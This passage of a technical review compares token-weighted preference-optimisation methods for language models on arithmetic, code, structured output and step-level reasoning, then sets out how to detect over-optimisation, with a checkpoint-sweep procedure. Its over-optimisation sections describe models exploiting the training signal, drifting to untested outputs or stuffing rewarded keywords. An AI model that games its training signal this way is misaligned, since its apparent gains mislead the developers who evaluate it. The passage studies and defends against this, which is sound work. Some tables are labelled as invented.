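| TBPO-A | 39.04 | 79.22 |

TBPO scored four to five points higher than DPO on both models, a gap that chance would not easily produce. TDPO scored six points lower than DPO on Mistral and about the same on Llama, so working token by token does not guarantee better arithmetic.

The preference runs all began from public SFT checkpoints, but the SFT row reports scores after Nguyen and colleagues trained those checkpoints further on the chosen responses, at a learning rate 400 times that of the preference runs. If this extra training damaged Mistral's arithmetic, part of the rise from 18.49 to 34.87 is damage that DPO avoided, and DPO may have taught the model less than the full difference. The table doesn't include a score for the original checkpoint, which would settle this. The comparison between DPO and TBPO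 is unaffected because both started from the same checkpoints.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gains to the importance of early choices. In one of their examples, three quarters of the students in a year have a desktop computer and 20 students do not. The TBPO model writes that a quarter of the total is 20 and gets 80. The baseline model starts by subtracting 20 from 75, which makes the rest of its working useless, and it ends with 24.44 students. The explanation is plausible, though the paper illustrates it with only two chosen examples. The importance of early choices would also help explain why TBPO did well even though its loss ignores the end of the longer response, where the final answer often is.

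The advantage depends on clean labels. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pairs, TBPO's scores on Llama fell to 74.60 and 74.35, about the same as those of DPO trained on the original labels. They did not train DPO on the swapped labels, so it is unclear which method's scores would fall more.

### Why one study found a loss and the other a gain

DPO appears in both studies. It lowered the average in the first and raised it in the second, so most of the disagreement must come from the set-up and not from token-level training. At least four things differed:

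- **Model.** Pythia 1.4B was near the floor on most of the tests, whereas the 7B and 8B models had abilities that training could visibly improve or harm.
- **Data.** UltraFeedback covers a wider range of instructions than HH does.
- **Benchmarks.** The first study included IFEval, the source of most of its losses. The second did not, and GSM8K alone accounts for much of its gain. Without GSM8K, DPO's lead over SFT on Mistral shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.2.
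- **Starting point.** The SFT model in the first study is the one from which preference training began. In the second it is a separate, more heavily trained model.

Training on UltraFeedback doesn't reliably improve arithmetic either. When Zhu and colleagues added a layer trained on this dataset to Qwen2.5 7B, the model got worse at GSM8K. Qwen's initial score was much higher than Mistral's, so it had more room to fall.

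A developer therefore has to run this check on the actual model and data. The most important comparison is with the exact checkpoint from which preference training began. The developer should choose benchmarks on which that checkpoint scores well above chance, and report instruction-following separately. Comparison with a DPO run on the same pairs then shows whether the token-level loss helped.

### Code

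Code is a harder test for token weights. Christopoulou and colleagues had StarCoder-1B write 100 solutions to each training problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and ran them against unit tests. Programs that passed every test could serve as chosen responses, and programs that failed could serve as rejected ones. Only 183 training problems had enough of each.

The table gives scores in per cent on MBPP's test problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes all the tests, and pass@100 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

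| Training | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.22 | 38.41 | 17.83 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| SimPO | 14.55 | 45.73 | 22.89 | 59.20 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

DPO did best on HumanEval, though TDPO1 tied with it on pass@100. SparsePO led only on MBPP's pass@100, where its shared-mask version solved 12 more of the 500 test problems than DPO did. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that SparsePO's programs may be more varied. Variety helps a system that can write many programs and test them all, but someone who asks for one program would be slightly better off with DPO.

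The HumanEval scores also slightly overstate the performance of every trained model, because Christopoulou and colleagues tried eight values of beta for each method and kept the one that scored best on HumanEval itself.

They attribute SparsePO's weak results to the difficulty of identifying which tokens make a program work. Suppose a function should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, but it loops over `range(1, n)`, which in Python stops at n − 1, and then returns `total`. A programmer could fix it by changing the loop to `range(1, n + 1)` or by returning `total + n`, but making both changes would break it again. Neither line is wrong by itself, so the error can't be traced to one particular token, whereas an insult like "stupid" is usually easier to locate.

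This difficulty may also explain why SparsePO's reward mask kept most of the tokens in a program. A mask that keeps nearly every token has little advantage over DPO.

### Protecting labels in structured output

Structured output is a more promising case, because a few tokens often do decide whether it is right. A program might ask a model to extract facts from a scientific abstract as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Consider two invented records:

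| | Record |
|---|---|
| Chosen | `{"text": "beam search", "type": "Method"}` |
| Rejected | `{"text": "beam search", "type": "Task"}` |

The two records in each pair are almost identical except for the label. *TAB-PO* describes two ways DPO can go wrong on such pairs. "Gradient dilution" means that part of the training signal goes to brackets, field names and other formatting. "Preferred-token erosion" is likelihood displacement at the level of single tokens, where the correct label becomes less likely even though the margin between the records grows.

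TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss and adds an SFT term for the chosen response, but only at tokens where the policy's probability $p_t$ is below a threshold $\tau$ (tau):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{t:\, p_t^+ < \tau} -\log p_t^+$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens below the threshold and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and the policy gives "Method" a probability of 30 per cent, the label contributes 1.2 to the sum, while a closing bracket at 99 per cent contributes nothing. The term also applies to words before the first difference, where DPO gives no signal.

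The threshold selects tokens that the model predicts with low confidence, whether or not they are labels. In JSON they often are labels, because the formatting is so predictable. In ordinary prose, the same rule would select many harmless words, as ConfPO's rule does. TAB-PO's success with JSON is therefore weak evidence that it would help in open conversation.

The training pairs matter at least as much as the loss. The rejected records have the right format but contain a plausible mistake, such as a wrong label, a missing or extra record, or a wrong link between records. Experts supplied 40 per cent of the pairs. A program generated the rest, with label errors based on the mistakes the SFT model made on validation data.

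The table shows how well models identified relations between scientific terms in SciERC, an information-extraction dataset. F1 combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | SFT | DPO | TDPO | TI-DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 38.3 |
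| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 49.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 58.7 |

TAB-PO beat the best rival method in 39 of 42 comparisons across SciERC and the clinical dataset PV-Miner. The three exceptions were all in finding the right stretch of source text, where labels matter less. The other token-level methods, TDPO and TI-DPO, were usually no better than DPO. DPO sometimes lowered scores on PV-Miner. For example, it reduced Qwen2.5 1.5B's F1 for broad categories from 73.4 to 68.3, while TAB-PO raised it to 78.8.

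The baselines included DPO-Positive but not the obvious simpler alternative, DPO with a plain SFT term on every chosen token. An ablation gives some evidence that selecting tokens helps, since performance fell when the threshold let in too many tokens or too few. For a developer who needs structured output, the plain SFT term is still worth trying first, because it takes one line of code and has no threshold to tune.

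### Finding the step that went wrong

To avoid penalising the correct parts of a wrong mathematics solution, researchers have tried to find the point where it goes wrong. Step-DPO, from Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, is the best-known early method. It builds each training pair as follows:

1. The model solves a problem in numbered steps and gets a wrong answer.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first incorrect step, which becomes the rejected response.
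3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen response.

The loss is the same as DPO's, but the prompt also includes the correct steps before the first mistake. Both responses therefore continue from the same text, and training ignores everything after the first mistake. This is sensible because later steps may be sound reasoning from a wrong number.

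With 5,000 training pairs, Qwen2 7B solved 55.8 per cent of the MATH problems after Step-DPO, 55.0 after DPO and 54.8 after SFT. For the 72B model, the scores were 64.1, 62.5 and 61.7. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 7B result could easily be chance and the 72B result is only suggestive. When GPT-4 wrote the correct steps instead of the model itself, the 7B model reached only 55.1 per cent. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the low probability that the model gives to text written by others.

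In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that make a solution fail. They took wrong solutions by Llama 3 8B and had the model finish each one 64 times from every token. A critical token is the first one from which no attempt succeeds and after which the success rate stays below 5 per cent. In one example, the solution fails after the word "owed", while "paid" would often have led to the right answer.

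The critical token is usually not the word a person would mark as the error. The two differed in 65 per cent of 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, and in 87 per cent of cases for MATH. Sometimes the critical token comes before the error, because an early choice of words commits the model to a bad approach before it writes anything false. It can also come after the error, presumably because the model could still have corrected itself. Human marks on reasoning may therefore be accurate and still miss the best place to intervene.

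When Lin and colleagues made the model choose a different token in place of the critical one, about 30 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and over 90 per cent of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. The second figure is partly a result of how critical tokens are defined, because the text before one would usually have led to some successes anyway.

Finding critical tokens this way takes over half a million extra generated tokens per GSM8K solution. The training method, cDPO, estimates them with two models instead, one fine-tuned on correct solutions ($p_+$) and one on wrong solutions ($p_-$). At the published setting, each token in a rejected solution gets the weight

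$$w_t^- = 1 - s_t, \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{Z_t} \cdot \frac{p_+(y_t)^2}{p_-(y_t)}$$

where $Z_t$ makes the scores add up to 1 over the vocabulary. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. Suppose "paid" and "owed" are the only options, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent under the first model and 40 and 60 under the second. The weight is then 0.96 for "owed" and 0.04 for "paid".

In this formula, $s_t$ equals the token's probability when the two models agree completely, so any unlikely token gets a large weight whether or not it is critical. Part of cDPO's effect may therefore resemble that of ConfPO, which favours unpredictable tokens.

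The next table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K. RPO is DPO with an SFT term on the chosen response.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 67.0 |
| SFT | 61.2 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 59.7 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| SFT, then TDPO | 62.3 | 83.3 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| DPO | 59.6 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 70.5 |
| RPO | 67.5 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 75.4 |
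| cDPO | 67.9 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |

DPO after SFT made the 8B model slightly worse. cDPO gave the best result for every model, beating DPO by 6.7 points on average. But RPO, which treats each response as a whole, beat DPO by 4.9 points on average and came within half a point of cDPO on the 8B model. Most of the improvement seems to come from keeping correct solutions likely. cDPO also does this, because it gives words that appear in both solutions more weight in the chosen one than in the rejected one.

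Most later methods work with steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a reward model to score every step, so the loss can use more than the first mistake. *GPO* (2025) concentrates on critical steps, and its DPO version beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported results, by 1 to 7 points. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes similar training for agents, including a method that finds the action that caused a failure and replaces it with a tested correction. Researchers were still using Step-DPO in late 2026. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) applies it in rounds, and the latest model generates new pairs for each round.

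*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general shift from comparing whole solutions to comparing steps. Steps are a reasonable compromise because they are usually long enough for someone to judge as right or wrong, while single tokens often aren't.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers who mainly want better reasoning now tend to use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer, so no preference pairs are needed. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls RLVR the standard recipe for teaching language models to reason. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi 1.5 and Qwen3 among the systems that depend on it. Developers still use preference losses alongside RLVR, as in the DPO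 stage of OLMo 3.

The usual RLVR algorithm is GRPO, which also appears in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a published training recipe. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets an advantage that depends on how its reward $r^{(k)}$ compares with the others:

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and one solution in four is correct, the correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. This is DPO's problem in a worse form, because a solution can be thousands of tokens long. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) says that how to divide the reward among tokens is still underexplored.

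Much of the work in 2025 used the entropy of the model's predictions to find the important tokens. Some methods trained only on the tokens with the highest entropy, and others gave those tokens more reward. *Margin-Guided Token Credit* instead uses the gap between the two most likely tokens. It assigns a score of 0 when the gap is 0.9 or more and 1 when it is 0.3 or less. It then uses these scores to redistribute the advantage within each solution without changing the average.

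Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities can rank tokens differently. If two words have a probability of 50 per cent each, the entropy is 0.69 and the gap is zero. If one word has 92 per cent and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is higher, at 0.83, even though the model strongly favours one word. The gap is 0.92, so the margin-based method gives that token no extra credit. The method needs no extra model runs, and it raised average accuracy by 6.55 points on a 2-billion-parameter model (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0) and by 4.75 points on Qwen3 4B. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) also uses a measure other than entropy, selecting tokens by how far their probability distributions deviate according to a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

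These results are more encouraging than most of those for token-weighted preference losses, but they don't transfer directly to preference methods. In RLVR, the model writes new solutions throughout training, and a program checks each answer. A preference method usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, whose labels may reflect tone or length as much as correctness. An uncertain token in a mathematics solution is often a choice between approaches, while in a chat reply it may just be a choice between two equally good adjectives.

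## Checking for over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the training signal rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. In conventional RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training and learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model and never scores new responses. Adding token weights to the DPO loss doesn't necessarily prevent this.

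### How DPO over-optimises without a reward model

Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, it places no direct limit on responses outside the pair. Suppose the reference model can continue "That is a" with three words, and the data prefer "fair" to "stupid":

| Word | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 40% | 72% | 9% |
| stupid | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| purple | 20% | 20% | 90% |

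Both policies make "fair" nine times as likely as "stupid", so they have the same DPO loss. But policy B nearly always writes "purple", which no rater compared with anything. Training can produce a policy like B through likelihood displacement.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that preference data cover a tiny share of possible responses, so many policies can reach the same loss, including some that put most of their probability on responses outside the data. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, three preference losses all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data, and repeated DPO runs moved it in different ways.

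They also offer a token-level explanation, based on the view of DPO in *From r to Q*. There, the value of a partial response depends on every possible next token $z$:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{v(z)/\beta}$$

where $v(z)$ is the token's reward plus the value of what follows. Suppose one token has a probability of 1 per cent under the reference model, and the policy wrongly values it at 1 when it should be 0, like all the others. With beta at 1, this mistake raises $V$ by 0.017. With beta at 0.1, it raises $V$ by 0.54. A small beta therefore makes training much more sensitive to errors about tokens that the data never tested.

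The KL penalty behind DPO ought to limit such drift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why it often doesn't. Near the start of training, when the margin $m$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\log \sigma(m) \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The middle term increases the margin, and the squared term limits the increase. The squared term acts like a KL penalty only if the responses in the pairs come from the current policy. In ordinary DPO the pairs are fixed during training, so the resemblance weakens as the policy moves away. In a small example with four possible responses and a low beta, the squared term could even work against the KL penalty.

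### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov and colleagues ran the original experiments on Reddit TL;DR summaries, using 92,000 preference pairs and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared DPO with two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's loss with $(m-1)^2$, which pulls the margin $m$ towards 1. SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-m)$, which stops training on a pair once its margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of beta for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

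For all three methods, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a low beta, most of the 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or no decline with the largest model. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised on Gemma 2 2B with the HH data.

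Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$. A run that peaks at a KL of 10 would therefore have lost its entire gain by a KL of about 74. Since $R$ is zero when there is no drift, a developer who fits the formula to win rates should add a constant for the starting model's win rate.

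The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall, but not the formula's exact shape.

For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was a useful guide to its win rate. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality, but the win rate still fell at high divergence.

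The same pattern appears in later studies of newer models. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the humped curve as common among direct methods. In the importance-sampling study, with beta at 0.01, Llama 3.2 3B produced its best summaries after training on 30 to 40 per cent of the data, and their quality then declined. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the summaries, so a mismatch between labels and scores can't explain the decline.

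There is less agreement about what to call the problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes it as overfitting to the training pairs, unlike the exploitation of a reward model in RLHF. But He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, ran DPO on HH and found that as the KL divergence grew, the model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which it had not written, kept improving, while the win rate of its own answers peaked and then fell. Ordinary overfitting should have made the model worse at ranking new pairs.

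The same experiment supports stopping DPO early rather than abandoning it. At low KL divergence, DPO had higher win rates than RLHF did at a comparable divergence. RLHF's win rate did not decline over the range tested.

Both teams also propose remedies. IS-DPO, the importance-sampling method, multiplies each pair's loss by the policy's probability of the two responses divided by the reference model's. If the log-ratios sum to −1.0 for one response and −4.0 for the other, as in an example from the first section, the weight is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. Pairs whose responses have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model therefore have almost no effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight to keep training stable, but their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, when a cap requires the smaller.

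On HH, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to the dataset's in 74.0 per cent of comparisons, and DPO's in 71.1 per cent. Ultra-DPO adds a training term for responses that the policy writes itself and, like IS-DPO, does not weight individual tokens. It beat the SFT model in 87.8 per cent of comparisons on HH, compared with 84.3 per cent for DPO, and kept improving at divergences where DPO had begun to decline. It could still over-optimise when the penalty on the new term was too weak.

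### When likelier chosen responses don't help

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that keeping the chosen responses as likely as possible, a natural remedy for falling probabilities, doesn't reliably improve a model. They trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other systems, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

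The best models were usually in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of chosen responses and the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected ones, and they had the highest value for neither. After about 1,000 training steps, an excessive gap was associated with worse answers, especially under DPO and IPO.

Models whose chosen responses had become somewhat less likely wrote more varied text, and Shi and colleagues credit this variety for the models' better answers to new prompts. Models that kept the probability of those responses high did better on two sets of factual questions. A developer of a question-answering system might therefore accept less variety in return for better recall.

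These results complicate the advice to add an SFT term. The term made little difference in these experiments unless it changed the likelihood of the chosen responses, and a higher likelihood could be harmful. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that win rates rose and then fell as held-out chosen responses became less likely. A modest fall in likelihood is normal and may be necessary, but a steep one is a reason to check what the model is writing instead.

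Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs in the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is a reversal in their entropy. This invented example uses three words for simplicity, and "fair" is the word in the chosen response:

| Stage | fair | good | odd | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.16 |
| Midway | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.56 |
| Late | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.75 |

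Entropy first rises because acceptable alternatives become more likely, then falls once the model concentrates on a different word. In the DPO and IPO runs, this turning point often coincided with the peak in the win rate.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which Shi and colleagues saw with the hinge loss. Entropy kept rising in those runs, but probability shifted to unlikely tokens, which can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy drops below a threshold, but the right threshold will vary between models, so the turning point is easier to use.

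The evidence for both signs comes from one family of models, and the second sign applied to only one loss function. The finding about margins has broader support, since He and colleagues also found that the ranking of pairs improved while answers got worse.

### Do token weights reduce the problem?

The best evidence in favour comes from ConfPO, which trains only on the less predictable tokens. Yoon and colleagues trained Mistral-Base 7B and Llama-3-Base 8B with various settings and plotted the quality of each model's answers against its KL divergence. ConfPO's curve was above SimPO's for both models, meaning its answers were better at the same divergence.

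Yoon and colleagues' explanation is conjecture. They write that the improvement "could be attributed" to avoiding meaningless drift on unimportant tokens, and in their limitations section they call for further study of the effect. They report total divergence but not how much of it occurred at the selected tokens. They found that selecting tokens at random lowers win rates, but their test doesn't show how random selection would perform at equal divergence.

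A rough calculation gives the conjecture some support. ConfPO and SimPO both average log-probabilities. With beta at 2, raising the margin by 1 through the chosen response alone requires raising that response's average log-probability by 0.5. For a response of 100 tokens, the total increase is 50 under SimPO, but only 20 under ConfPO if it selects 40 of the tokens. However, on Llama-3-Base, ConfPO worked best with beta at 1, which raises its total to 40 and removes most of the difference.

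Length also complicates the comparison, because ConfPO's AlpacaEval answers were 52 per cent longer than SimPO's on Llama-3-Base. They were only 1 per cent longer on Mistral-Base, so the Mistral result is the cleaner evidence. The paper's detailed Arena-Hard results can't resolve this, because they list the same length and confidence interval for ConfPO in all four settings, which looks like a copying error.

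The main objection to token weights is that they could reward keywords. Losses that add up log-ratios, such as DPO's, make this more likely. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a total gap of 30 between the two responses. If that gap is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each token's probability changes by a factor of 1.35, compared with a factor of 20 if it is spread over 10 tokens. A model trained this way might replace "stupid" with an equally rude word, or put "thoughtful" into every compliment. This is also conjecture, since none of the experiments here included a count of such words.

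By contrast, SparsePO's large divergence on film reviews was measured. But that test had no independent judge, so it couldn't show whether the extra divergence made the reviews worse.

The evidence on variety is mixed. In the TBPO paper, Nguyen and colleagues compared answers to 100 UltraFeedback prompts by the entropy of the model's predictions, the overlap between its answers (self-BLEU) and the share of distinct words. TIS-DPO had the lowest entropy and the most overlap. Its heavy weights on a few tokens could be the reason, but it may also have drifted further from the reference model, which the comparison did not control for. TBPO, also a token-level method, had the best balance of the three measures, so token-level optimisation doesn't have to make answers more alike.

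### A test procedure

A developer can test for over-optimisation as follows:

1. Train with at least three values of beta and save checkpoints at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the data. If the win rate is still rising at the end, train for longer.
2. Do the same with plain DPO and with a random control. For the control, shuffle the token weights within each response. This keeps the number and size of the weights but breaks their link to particular words.
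3. Have each checkpoint answer the same new prompts, and measure the KL divergence along its answers. Report the total per answer and the average per token, because longer answers accumulate more divergence.
4. Ask people, or a model that did not label the training pairs, to compare the answers with the SFT model's. Plot the length-controlled win rate against KL, with one curve per method.
5. On held-out preference pairs, record the log-probability of the chosen responses and the divergence at each position. Compare the positions with high weights to the rest. Also record answer length, and the entropy and total probability of the top ten tokens.

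If computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, an estimate from sampled tokens will do. For a token that the policy has written, let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The estimate is

$$\rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

In the first section's example, where the policy moved from an even split to 80 and 20 per cent, the estimates are 0.095 and 0.584. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the exact divergence of 0.19. Nguyen and colleagues use an estimator of this kind in TBPO-A.

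### Where to stop in an invented sweep

The next table uses invented numbers to show part of such a sweep for a token-weighted model. The margin is the average on held-out pairs, and the win rates come from 1,000 prompts.

| Beta | Data used | KL | Margin | Win rate | Entropy (bits) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 4 | 0.4 | 57% | 1.30 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9 | 0.8 | 62% | 1.42 | 158 |
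| 0.1 | 75% | 14 | 1.1 | 63% | 1.45 | 165 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20 | 1.3 | 61% | 1.38 | 178 |
| 0.03 | 25% | 16 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.44 | 168 |
| 0.03 | 50% | 36 | 0.9 | 58% | 1.25 | 196 |
| 0.03 | 75% | 60 | 1.2 | 52% | 1.05 | 225 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 85 | 1.4 | 47% | 0.90 | 250 |

The margin rises throughout both runs, so someone watching only the training signal would keep the last checkpoint. With beta at 0.03, that checkpoint loses to the SFT model more often than it wins. Margins are comparable only within a run, because beta multiplies them.

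The highest win rate is 63 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The previous checkpoint reaches 62 per cent with a KL of 9 instead of 14 and slightly shorter answers. It is sensible to choose the checkpoint with the lowest KL within one standard error of the best win rate, which here means stopping halfway through the data with beta at 0.1. Entropy falls too late to identify this point, but the fall is a reason to avoid the last checkpoint.

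Comparing only the final checkpoints would make the lower beta look far worse than it is. After training on a quarter of the data, the model with the lower beta had a win rate of 62 per cent at a KL of 16, close to what the higher beta achieved at a similar KL.

To judge the weights themselves, the developer compares methods at the same divergence. Suppose that at a KL of 9, the model with the real weights wins 61 per cent of comparisons, DPO wins 56 and the model with shuffled weights wins 55. The real weights then probably add about six points. If the positions with high weights also account for a larger share of the drift than they do under DPO, the result fits the explanation Yoon and colleagues suggest. If the shuffled weights had also reached 61 per cent, it would have mattered little which words received high weights.

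Picking the best of eight checkpoints slightly exaggerates its quality, so the chosen settings need another run with a new random seed and fresh prompts. At the same time, the developer can check for keywords by listing the 50 words with the highest average weights and counting how often each appears in the SFT model's answers and in the new model's. If "thoughtful" has gone from 3 per cent of answers to 40 per cent, someone should read those answers before trusting the win rate.
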